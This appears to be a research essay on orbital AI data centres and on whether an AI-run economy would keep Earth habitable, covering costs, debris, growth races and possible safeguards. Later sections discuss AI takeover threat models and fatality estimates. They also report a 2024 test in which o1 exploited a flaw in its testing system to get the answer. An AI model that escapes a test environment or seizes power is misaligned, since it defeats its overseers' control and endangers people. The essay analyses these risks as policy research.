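Launch cost depends as much on the weight of the satellites as on the price per kilogram. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* quotes a statement in which Elon Musk assumes 10 kilograms per kilowatt of computing. The consultancy BCG estimates that launching a gigawatt would cost about $30 billion at today's prices, which implies 20 kilograms per kilowatt. Turyshev adds up the panels, batteries, radiators and structure and gets 34–59 kilograms per kilowatt.

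| Satellite mass per kilowatt | Launch cost of 1 gigawatt at $1,500/kg | At $200/kg | Starship flights at 200 tonnes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | $15 billion | $2 billion | 50 |
| 20 kg | $30 billion | $4 billion | 100 |
| 34–59 kg | $51–89 billion | $7–12 billion | 170–295 |

If Starship flew 145 times a year with full loads of 200 tonnes, it could launch about 3 gigawatts a year at Musk's weight per kilowatt, or 0.5–0.9 gigawatts at Turyshev's. Data centres on the ground are likely to add more than 20 gigawatts a year until 2030. Turyshev calculates that, at 40 kilograms per kilowatt, data centres in orbit can compete with those on the ground only if building and launching a satellite together cost no more than $250–1,000 a kilogram. Launch alone costs about $3,400 a kilogram on a Falcon 9, SpaceX's main rocket.

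Andrew McCalip, an engineer at the space startup Varda, has published a calculator that compares the total costs of data centres on Earth and in orbit. *Crunching the numbers* reports that building a one-gigawatt data centre on Earth and running it for five years would cost $15.9 billion. The orbital version would cost about $42.4 billion, according to an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. The $15.9 billion looks too low to include AI chips, which could cost another $30 billion a gigawatt in either place. Adding that to both totals would cut the ratio of orbital to ground costs from 2.7 to about 1.6. Repairs favour Earth, because a technician there can swap a failed chip, while a satellite operator has to launch spare chips in advance or lose the capacity.

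Musk has predicted that space will be the cheapest place for AI computing within two or three years. Google's target of the mid-2030s is more plausible given the number of flights required, but it still depends on Starship flying more often than regulators have approved.

### Exhaust, burning satellites and debris

Launching the satellites would probably emit less carbon than the power plants they replaced. A Starship flight burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane, which produces nearly 3,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Musk's goal of adding 100 gigawatts a year would take about 5,000 flights a year at the satellite weight he assumes, and those flights would emit 15 million tonnes. Generating 100 gigawatts from gas on the ground would emit about 350 million tonnes every year. Launches would emit less even if the satellites were six times as heavy, but this comparison leaves out emissions from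 the factories that make rockets and satellites.

Soot is a less certain problem. Rockets release it high in the atmosphere, where it stays for years and absorbs sunlight. Methane engines should produce less than kerosene ones, but scientists have few measurements of soot from either.

Starlink's newest satellites last about five years, according to Mediasat's *SpaceX отримала дозвіл на запуск мільйона супутників для космічних дата-центрів* (2026). If Starmind's lasted as long, keeping a million in orbit would require replacing 200,000 a year. People have launched only about 28,000 satellites since 1957. Around 550 old satellites would burn up in the atmosphere every day. At the weight Musk gives for each satellite, that would be 500,000 tonnes a year, many times most estimates of how much meteor dust falls naturally.

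Much of a satellite is aluminium, which burns to aluminium oxide when it re-enters the atmosphere, and chemists suspect that these particles speed up the destruction of ozone. The size of the effect is unknown. According to Canales, the FCC approved Starmind without an environmental review. Like DuPont's PFOA, this pollution could harm people without damaging the equipment that causes it. Thinner ozone would let more ultraviolet light reach people and crops but would not affect a server in a building.

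Starmind could also make orbits dangerously crowded. About 17,000 active satellites now circle Earth, roughly two-thirds of them Starlink's, according to iDNES.cz's *Datacentrum ve výšce 1000 kilometrů?*. Starmind would orbit between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up. Air resistance usually pulls fragments out of the lowest of these orbits within years, but debris near 1,000 kilometres can stay up for centuries. One collision there could cause others and damage the satellites that people rely on for storm warnings and crop monitoring. La Voce di Venezia's *Starmind* reports objections about debris and crowding from Amazon and Viasat, which have their own satellite businesses to protect. It also reports that astronomers fear for their observations.

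### What would leave Earth and what would stay

A satellite doesn't need farmland, cooling water or a grid connection. If Google and xAI did their computing in orbit, Google would not need water from The Dalles and xAI would not need gas turbines near Boxtown. Most of the waste heat would miss Earth, though a little would still reach it from radiators facing the planet.

The benefits would be much larger in an economy that used a hundred times as much energy, since its solar panels could cover about a third of all land. Google's researchers estimate that the dawn-dusk orbits have room for terawatts of computing, which would be an enormous amount for computing but a small share of the energy such an economy would use.

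Computing is also only a small part of AI infrastructure. Data centres use about 0.3% of the energy people use. Chip factories, which use a lot of water, would stay on the ground, along with mines, steelworks and robots. Forethought thinks that once launch becomes cheap, chip production may become the limit on growth. If it is right, moving computing into orbit would relieve the pressure on power lines but give companies a reason to build more chip factories. The metals in satellites that burn up are also lost, whereas companies can recycle the copper and aluminium in an old data centre. Still, a loss of 500,000 tonnes a year would be less than 1% of the aluminium that the world's smelters make.

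Companies can build in both places. Google is testing a satellite while its parent company invests heavily in data centres on the ground. Musk's companies plan Starmind and also run the Memphis data centre. If people find more uses for computing as it gets cheaper, a company that can make money from a new site in Louisiana and a new satellite will want both. Computing in orbit would spare land only if it were cheap enough to draw new construction away from the ground.

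McCalip's figures suggest that computing in orbit is nowhere near cheap enough. A gigawatt of computing running for five years uses about 44 million megawatt-hours, and putting it in orbit costs an extra $26.5 billion, or about $600 per megawatt-hour. Electricity on the ground would have to rise from around $50 to roughly $650 per megawatt-hour before orbit became cheaper. Solar developers could outbid wheat farmers for land at an electricity price of only about $100 per megawatt-hour, so at today's costs the option of moving to orbit would do nothing to protect farmland.

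Moving computing into orbit would start to protect farmland if engineers cut the extra cost to around $50 per megawatt-hour, a fall of more than 90%. AI companies would then have a reason to leave before they had bid the price of electricity up to $100. Laws could push companies into orbit sooner. A county moratorium makes a site unavailable at any price, and if enough places did what Loudoun has done, some companies might accept the higher cost.

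### Would machines in orbit care less about Earth?

Satellites would avoid the heatwaves and floods that can affect both people and data centres on the ground. Warming that killed people in Larkana would hardly change the heat a satellite had to shed. Lovelock expected machines to protect the living world because they would need a cool planet too, but that reason would be much weaker for machines in orbit.

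Orbital data centers would still need Earth's factories. Without new launches, a fleet of satellites that last five years would be mostly gone within a decade. An AI-run economy that did its computing in orbit would have reason to protect chip plants and launch sites from storms and rising seas, but those plants could filter their air and desalinate their water on a planet where few people could live. Orbital computing would stop depending on Earth's factories only if machines could build satellites from materials mined on the Moon or asteroids, and nobody is close to doing that.

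Moving computing into orbit would also give operators one small new reason to limit carbon dioxide. The gas warms the lower atmosphere but cools and shrinks the upper atmosphere, which reduces the drag that pulls debris down. An operator of a million satellites would want to avoid that, but would gain nothing from clean rivers or fertile soil.

Moving computing into orbit also changes who can put pressure on a company. Local voters have turned politicians against data centres on the ground, but a satellite has no neighbours to object to it, and no county board can refuse it a permit. The FCC says the licence for SpaceX's satellites serves the public interest by advancing American leadership in space and AI (David 2026, *SpaceX "Starmind" Constellation*). People in other countries will live under the same satellites, but they don't elect the government that licensed the constellation.

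National governments would keep more control than local ones. They license the rockets and the radio links, and the ground stations are on their territory. A government that wanted to shrink an orbital fleet could refuse to let its owner launch replacements, then wait for the old satellites to fail. That would take years, and it would work only while people still controlled the launch sites and no other country offered the owner a launch site.

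## What would it cost an AI-run economy to keep Earth habitable, and what could make it pay?

An AI-run economy that built most of its machines in space could leave Earth to people while giving up very little energy. At 100 watts of food each, 8 billion people need 0.8 terawatts (TW). Earth receives about 174,000 TW of sunlight, so an economy that could collect all the Sun's light would lose one part in 2.2 billion of its energy by leaving Earth's share alone.

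### The cost to machines that stay on Earth

An economy that can't expand beyond Earth would give up far more to keep the planet habitable, because crops turn very little sunlight into food. The world's 1.6 billion hectares of cropland receive roughly 3,000 TW of sunlight, thousands of times the energy in the food people eat. Solar panels at today's spacing could generate about 130 TW on the same land, more than six times all the energy people use now.

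If machines covered all of the world's ice-free land except cropland with solar panels, they would get about an eighth less energy than if they covered the cropland too. With the dense panels that Binder assumes, energy use would still be more than 200 times today's, and the waste heat could warm the planet by about 6 °C. Keeping Earth habitable would therefore require a limit on total energy use as well as sparing cropland.

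Keeping people alive without the fields would be much cheaper. Companies already grow edible bacteria on hydrogen made with electricity. If the process turned a fifth of the electricity into food energy, feeding everyone would take 4 TW, and the solar panels to supply it would cover an area equal to about 3% of today's cropland. But people would then depend on machines for every meal, and the planet might be too hot for them to go outside.

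### How fast a generous economy falls behind

Critch expects companies that spend nothing on people to outgrow those that do. Paul Christiano argued in the comments on Critch's post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* that this would happen very slowly. He wrote that if the average saver invests 99% of their income and one person invests 95%, that person's share of the world falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold.

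The loss is smaller if wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income invested. While the economy grows 10,000-fold, the 95% saver's wealth grows by 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900-fold, so their share of total wealth falls by 31%. They would lose half their share if they invested about 91.5% of their income.

The 5% that this saver spends is roughly what it would cost to keep everyone alive today. Supporting 8 billion people at the World Bank's extreme-poverty line of $3 a day would take about $8.8 trillion a year, around 5% of world output in the same prices. That is a miserable standard of living, but once the economy had grown a hundredfold, the same 5% would give each person nearly $300 a day.

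Most people invest much less than 95%. Christiano mentioned that the world saves about a quarter of its income. Someone who kept saving 25% while the economy grew 10,000-fold would become about ten times richer, but their share of the world's wealth would shrink to about a thousandth of its original size.

A person's share of total wealth matters because nobody can make more land. In the formula Barnett uses for wages, landowners always receive the same fraction of output, so rents grow as fast as the economy. The 25% saver would be ten times richer, but rents would be 10,000 times higher. The 95% saver could still afford about 70% as much land as before. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* reassures well-off readers that $25,000 in shares today would be worth $2.5 million after hundredfold growth. That would buy a lot of software and robot labour, but if rents had also risen a hundredfold,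 it would rent no more farmland than $25,000 does now.

Christiano added that taxes usually take far more from high savers than such a gap in investment would gain them, and that countries have typically lost wealth much faster through war. He also referred to a calculation by Carl Shulman, whose 2012 post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium imagines two civilisations racing to settle the universe. The "Locusts" care only about expanding, while the "Eudaimonians" want to create happy lives. The Eudaimonians expand as fast as they can and start creating happy lives only when there is nowhere left to expand. Their probes need to carry only a few extra instructions, so they might fall a hundredth of a light year behind while the Locusts travel 10 billion light years.

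One commenter on the post replied that this strategy needs a lot of foresight and self-control. It also works only for goals that can wait. People need breathable air while the machines are still expanding, so Shulman's calculation shows that an economy that expands first could provide generously for people later, but not that it would keep today's people alive in the meantime.

### The early race and the price of a heat limit

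Critch worries about the early years. He imagines two societies that both want to preserve human values. In one, a business culture that cares only about efficiency grows by steps too small to alarm its leaders. That society pulls ahead, and the other copies its methods to keep up. Christiano asked why the efficient culture would pull ahead, since people who care about others can invest too.

The more a society spends on its people, the further it falls behind rivals that reinvest more. At Binder's growth rates, a fully automated economy that reinvested all its output would grow 32-fold in five years, while one that reinvested half would grow only eightfold. A country that let its people consume half of its output could soon be too weak to defend them. If it spent only 5% on keeping them alive, the handicap would be much smaller, because its economy would still grow about 27-fold.

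A limit on waste heat would cost far more. Suppose governments held energy use on Earth at 25 times today's level, which would add about 1 watt of heat per square metre and eventually warm the planet by about 0.75 °C. An economy that doubled every year would reach the limit in less than five years. A rival that ignored the limit could keep growing for about seven more years, until it reached the 3,000-fold ceiling that Forethought estimates for solar power on Earth and was 120 times larger. If machines could build in space by then, the country that obeyed the limit could keep growing there and would face only the extra expense and delay of moving.

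Critch's worry about an early race is therefore more convincing for the heat limit than for food. Competitors could afford to feed people, but they would be under strong pressure to break a limit on energy use if others ignored it.

### Why a tiny price might still go unpaid

Some people who want to speed up AI argue that superintelligent machines, meaning machines far more capable than people, would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejects this in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He compares the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth to $77 out of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire. Arnault could easily spare $77, but that doesn't mean he will give it to someone who asks.

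Yudkowsky doesn't expect people to be able to buy the sunlight either. Arnault might value a biscuit at more than $77, but he wouldn't pay that much when he can buy one more cheaply elsewhere. Machines would have a commercial reason to leave people their sunlight only if people could use it to make something worth more to the machines than what the machines could make with it themselves.

Yudkowsky's argument also requires at least one AI that always seeks more energy. If an AI escaped and ran quietly on a one-kilowatt solar panel, he writes, its developer would consider it a failure and build another. He cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model, in which the computer it was meant to break into had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the testing system, used it to start a new copy of the computer, and had that copy print the answer. He thinks training AI on ever harder problems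 makes it more persistent in this way. He adds that even a lazy AI might build a hard-working one to serve it.

In the test, o1 persisted at a task that people had set, which is different from wanting unlimited energy. But Yudkowsky is right that needing only a little energy to keep people alive doesn't give a machine a reason to supply it. He also agrees that 0.8 TW of food energy would keep everyone alive if a superintelligent machine wanted them alive. So he and those who expect people to survive disagree mainly about whether machines would want to keep people alive.

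Machines might also see people as a threat. *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that people who had built one superintelligent machine could build another to compete with it. Sparing them would therefore carry a risk as well as use some sunlight. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that machines with a large enough advantage could guard against such dangers using few resources while letting people live. The machines would still have to care at least slightly whether people survive. The essay suggests they might pick up this much concern from training on human writing, and compares it to people's likely reluctance to let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out.

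### Would slight concern be enough?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks slight concern for humans would often be enough for AI systems to keep them alive. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), he considers a scenario in which AI systems seize nearly all power against their developers' intentions. He estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the systems' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. If the systems planned to settle other galaxies, they would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach through this delay.

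Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that the machines would have at least slight motivation to keep people alive. They might care a little themselves, or others might pay them to do it, such as aliens they expect to meet. He gives three reasons why slight motivation might not be enough:

- The machines might be impatient. At the 10% discount rate that DuPont's shareholders might have used, a year's delay reduces the value of everything that follows by about 9%, not a billionth.
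- Several AI systems might be competing in an industrial race, so that any one of them would lose a lot by protecting people.
- The machines might never get around to it, as people and organisations often neglect tiny goals unrelated to their main work.

He puts the chance of such a failure at about 20%, which leaves a roughly 70% chance that slight motivation exists and is enough. After accounting for the possibility of stronger concern, he estimates a 15% chance that industrial expansion would kill everyone. Including other causes, such as violence during the takeover, he expects about half of all people to die and puts the chance of extinction at 25%.

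These are personal guesses. One reader who found his reasoning sensible gave only a 10–15% chance that machines would care even slightly. In a separate reply, Levin expected either few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back rather than let industry kill them by accident.

Greenblatt's estimates cover people's survival but not Earth's habitability. He accepts that machines with only a slight motivation to keep people alive might boil the oceans and keep people in shelters. Preserving Earth would take more resources, though he still expects it to need less than a billionth of what the machines eventually have. An AI-run economy under competitive pressure would be more likely to choose the shelters.

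*Epistle to the Successor*, an appeal to future AI systems, gives them a reason to preserve Earth even if they don't care about people. Machines that expect to learn much more should avoid destroying something they might later want, because restoring living things may cost more than keeping them. This argument might persuade a patient machine, but an impatient one would have less reason to care what it might want later.

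### What could replace the old reasons

If machines might not keep Earth habitable on their own, people would need to give them a reason to. The dye-works owner kept his river clean because he drank from it, needed healthy dyers, and had neighbours who could punish him or whom he cared about. Each of the main safeguards would replace some of those reasons.

| Safeguard | Reason it would replace | How it could fail |
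|---|---|---|
| AI systems that value human life | Concern for other people | Their concern is too weak, or rivals without it take over |
| Secure human ownership of land and energy | Labour dependence | People sell or lose what they own |
| Environmental law | Pressure from other people | Regulators can't find out what firms do or make them pay |
| Taxes on AI | Labour dependence, in part | Firms that trade only with one another pay nothing |
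| Limits on energy use on Earth | Shared exposure | Rivals ignore the limit and outgrow those who obey |
| Treaties | Pressure from other people, across borders | A powerful country refuses to join |

### AI systems that value human life

Designers could give AI systems a lasting concern for people, which would be the closest replacement for the dye-works owner's fondness for his neighbours. It is the only safeguard in the table that could still work after people had lost every means of enforcing the others. Critch's first kind of remedy would require the same concern in every AI system and company.

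Greenblatt's shelters show that designers would need to specify what an AI system should value. If it valued only the number of living people, it might keep them in sealed buildings and use the fields for something else. It would have a reason to leave Earth habitable if it valued people's ability to live outdoors, grow food and breathe the air.

Developers can't yet be sure that a system has learned the values they intend, even if it behaves well in tests. Landry and Ellen argue that even the right values would fade as machines copied and changed themselves. Critch warns that competition could also undo good design. AI systems would therefore have to care enough about keeping Earth habitable to accept a real loss, or other safeguards would have to keep that loss small.

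### Ownership of land and energy

Secure ownership could give people back some bargaining power, since landowners can refuse to rent out a field just as dyers could stop work. A commenter, parrotrobot, argues that people could leave an automated society and build an economy like today's somewhere else, as long as they did not have to compete with machines for land and energy. Another commenter objects that there is no "somewhere else" left on Earth. Property law would have to create one by reserving fields, water and power plants for people.

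Landowners would have little reason to protect anyone else, and people without land would have nothing to withhold. A government could instead hold farmland in common and forbid its sale. US law does something similar for Native American tribes, whose reservation land the federal government mostly holds in trust. But ownership has not always protected tribal land, which shrank from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934 under a policy of dividing up reservations. Yudkowsky uses the seizure of Native American land as an example of how the gains from trading with people can be smaller than the value of the land they live on.

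Owning land also does not keep out heat or pollution. A farmer who still owns a field can lose the crop if machines elsewhere warm the planet by 6 °C.

### Environmental law for automated firms

Environmental law already influences companies, even though they have no bodies that pollution could harm. After the *Bestfoods* ruling weakened the threat of liability, plants put more toxic waste into the ground, so companies respond to penalties. Automated firms might respond even more consistently, because their software would calculate the cost of every pollutant release.

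That would also make them good at finding gaps in the law. A firm could put its dirtiest work into a subsidiary with no money, or expect to pay a penalty so far in the future that it barely affected the firm's decisions. Governments could close both gaps by collecting a deposit before a factory opens and returning it only if the site is clean. The US has required coal companies to put up money for restoring surface mines since 1977. The deposits would have to be large, because a poisoned aquifer can cost far more to restore than the factory above it earned.

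Laws would still work only if someone could measure the pollution and shut down a firm that refused to stop. Critch expects strict countries to loosen their rules as firms move elsewhere, and courts to struggle because cheap goods make the firms look harmless to consumers. Pollution law can avoid the courts' problem by limiting what a firm releases regardless of its prices, though a government that relied on the firm for food might not dare to enforce the limit.

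### Taxes on AI

As AI takes over work, governments will collect less from wages. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula for the most that labour taxes can raise as a share of the economy, *(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))*. Here *α* is the share of income that goes to capital, and *ε* measures how sensitive taxable labour income is to taxes. If *ε* is 0.5, labour taxes can raise at most about 46% of the economy when workers receive 60% of income, and about 9.5% when they receive 10%.

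Irwin and his colleagues recommend that researchers study a token tax, which would take a percentage of what AI companies charge for tokens. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes, and companies usually charge by the token. Governments would collect the tax where the customer is, so a company could not avoid it by moving a data centre abroad, and countries without AI companies would also receive money.

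The companies could under-report how many tokens they sold. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to check the numbers against their own records. If that failed, the tax office would charge a standard rate for each type of model, much as Norway uses standard prices to tax oil. Auditors would look inside the model only as a last resort. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two methods are still unsolved technical problems, and that a company running its own copy of an open model could avoid the tax altogether.

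Large countries could also block it. When European governments taxed the sales of digital companies, most of them American, the US threatened tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a group of countries could resist such threats better than one country could.

A token tax would give people some income to replace wages, so they could keep buying food and paying for cleaner air. But it would not make governments need healthy workers again, because their funding would come from AI companies. Irwin and colleagues recognise this danger and want countries to pass the tax before governments lose the incentive to do so.

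The tax has a more basic gap in an AI-run economy. Irwin and colleagues designed it for a stage when people are still the main consumers, and they set aside a later stage in which AI does most of the consuming too. The tax covers only sales to final consumers and exempts sales between businesses, to avoid discouraging investment. Under that exemption, the companies in Critch's production web would pay almost nothing. A tax on the energy, land and water that machines use would apply to those companies and give them a reason to use less.

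### Limits on energy use on Earth

A legal limit on energy use would partly replace the shared exposure that restrained the dye-works owner. Machines could tolerate far more warming than people can, so the law would set the limit at the point where warming starts to harm people. Governments could sell a fixed number of permits to use energy on Earth. As permits became expensive, companies would move computing to orbit or use energy more efficiently.

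Large-scale cheating would be hard to hide, because satellites can detect the heat from big power plants. Auditors would find it far harder to count tokens inside a private data centre. But someone would still have to act on the satellite data, and by then a rival that had ignored the limit for a few years could have a much larger economy and army.

Governments would need separate limits on waste heat, carbon emissions and land use. Permits for waste heat alone would treat a gas plant much like a nuclear one, although the gas plant's carbon dioxide would do far more damage. They also would not stop solar panels from displacing farms.

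### Treaties

Treaties would apply such limits across borders, where national laws and voters have no power. The most successful environmental treaty is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has ratified it. DuPont, then the largest maker of those chemicals, had come to support international limits after years of opposing them, partly because it expected to sell substitutes.

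Countries have had much less success in cutting carbon dioxide emissions, which come from millions of sources and from activities they are reluctant to give up. Controlling AI resembles both cases in some ways. A handful of companies make nearly all the most advanced chips, so inspectors would have few factories to watch. But governments expect military and economic advantages from AI, and there is no cheap substitute.

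Yudkowsky wants an international treaty that would shut down all development of superintelligent AI. People would go on running the economy, and they would still have the same reasons to keep Earth habitable, because their bodies depend on it and they need one another's work. A country that secretly broke the treaty could gain a decisive lead, so the others would need inspections and a credible threat of force.

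A treaty that only limited energy use or reserved farmland would require countries to give up less than a ban on superintelligent AI, and might be easier to agree on. But it would have to keep working after machines had become strong enough to ignore it. A ban would have to succeed while people still controlled the factories and armies, though its members would then have to keep it in force indefinitely.
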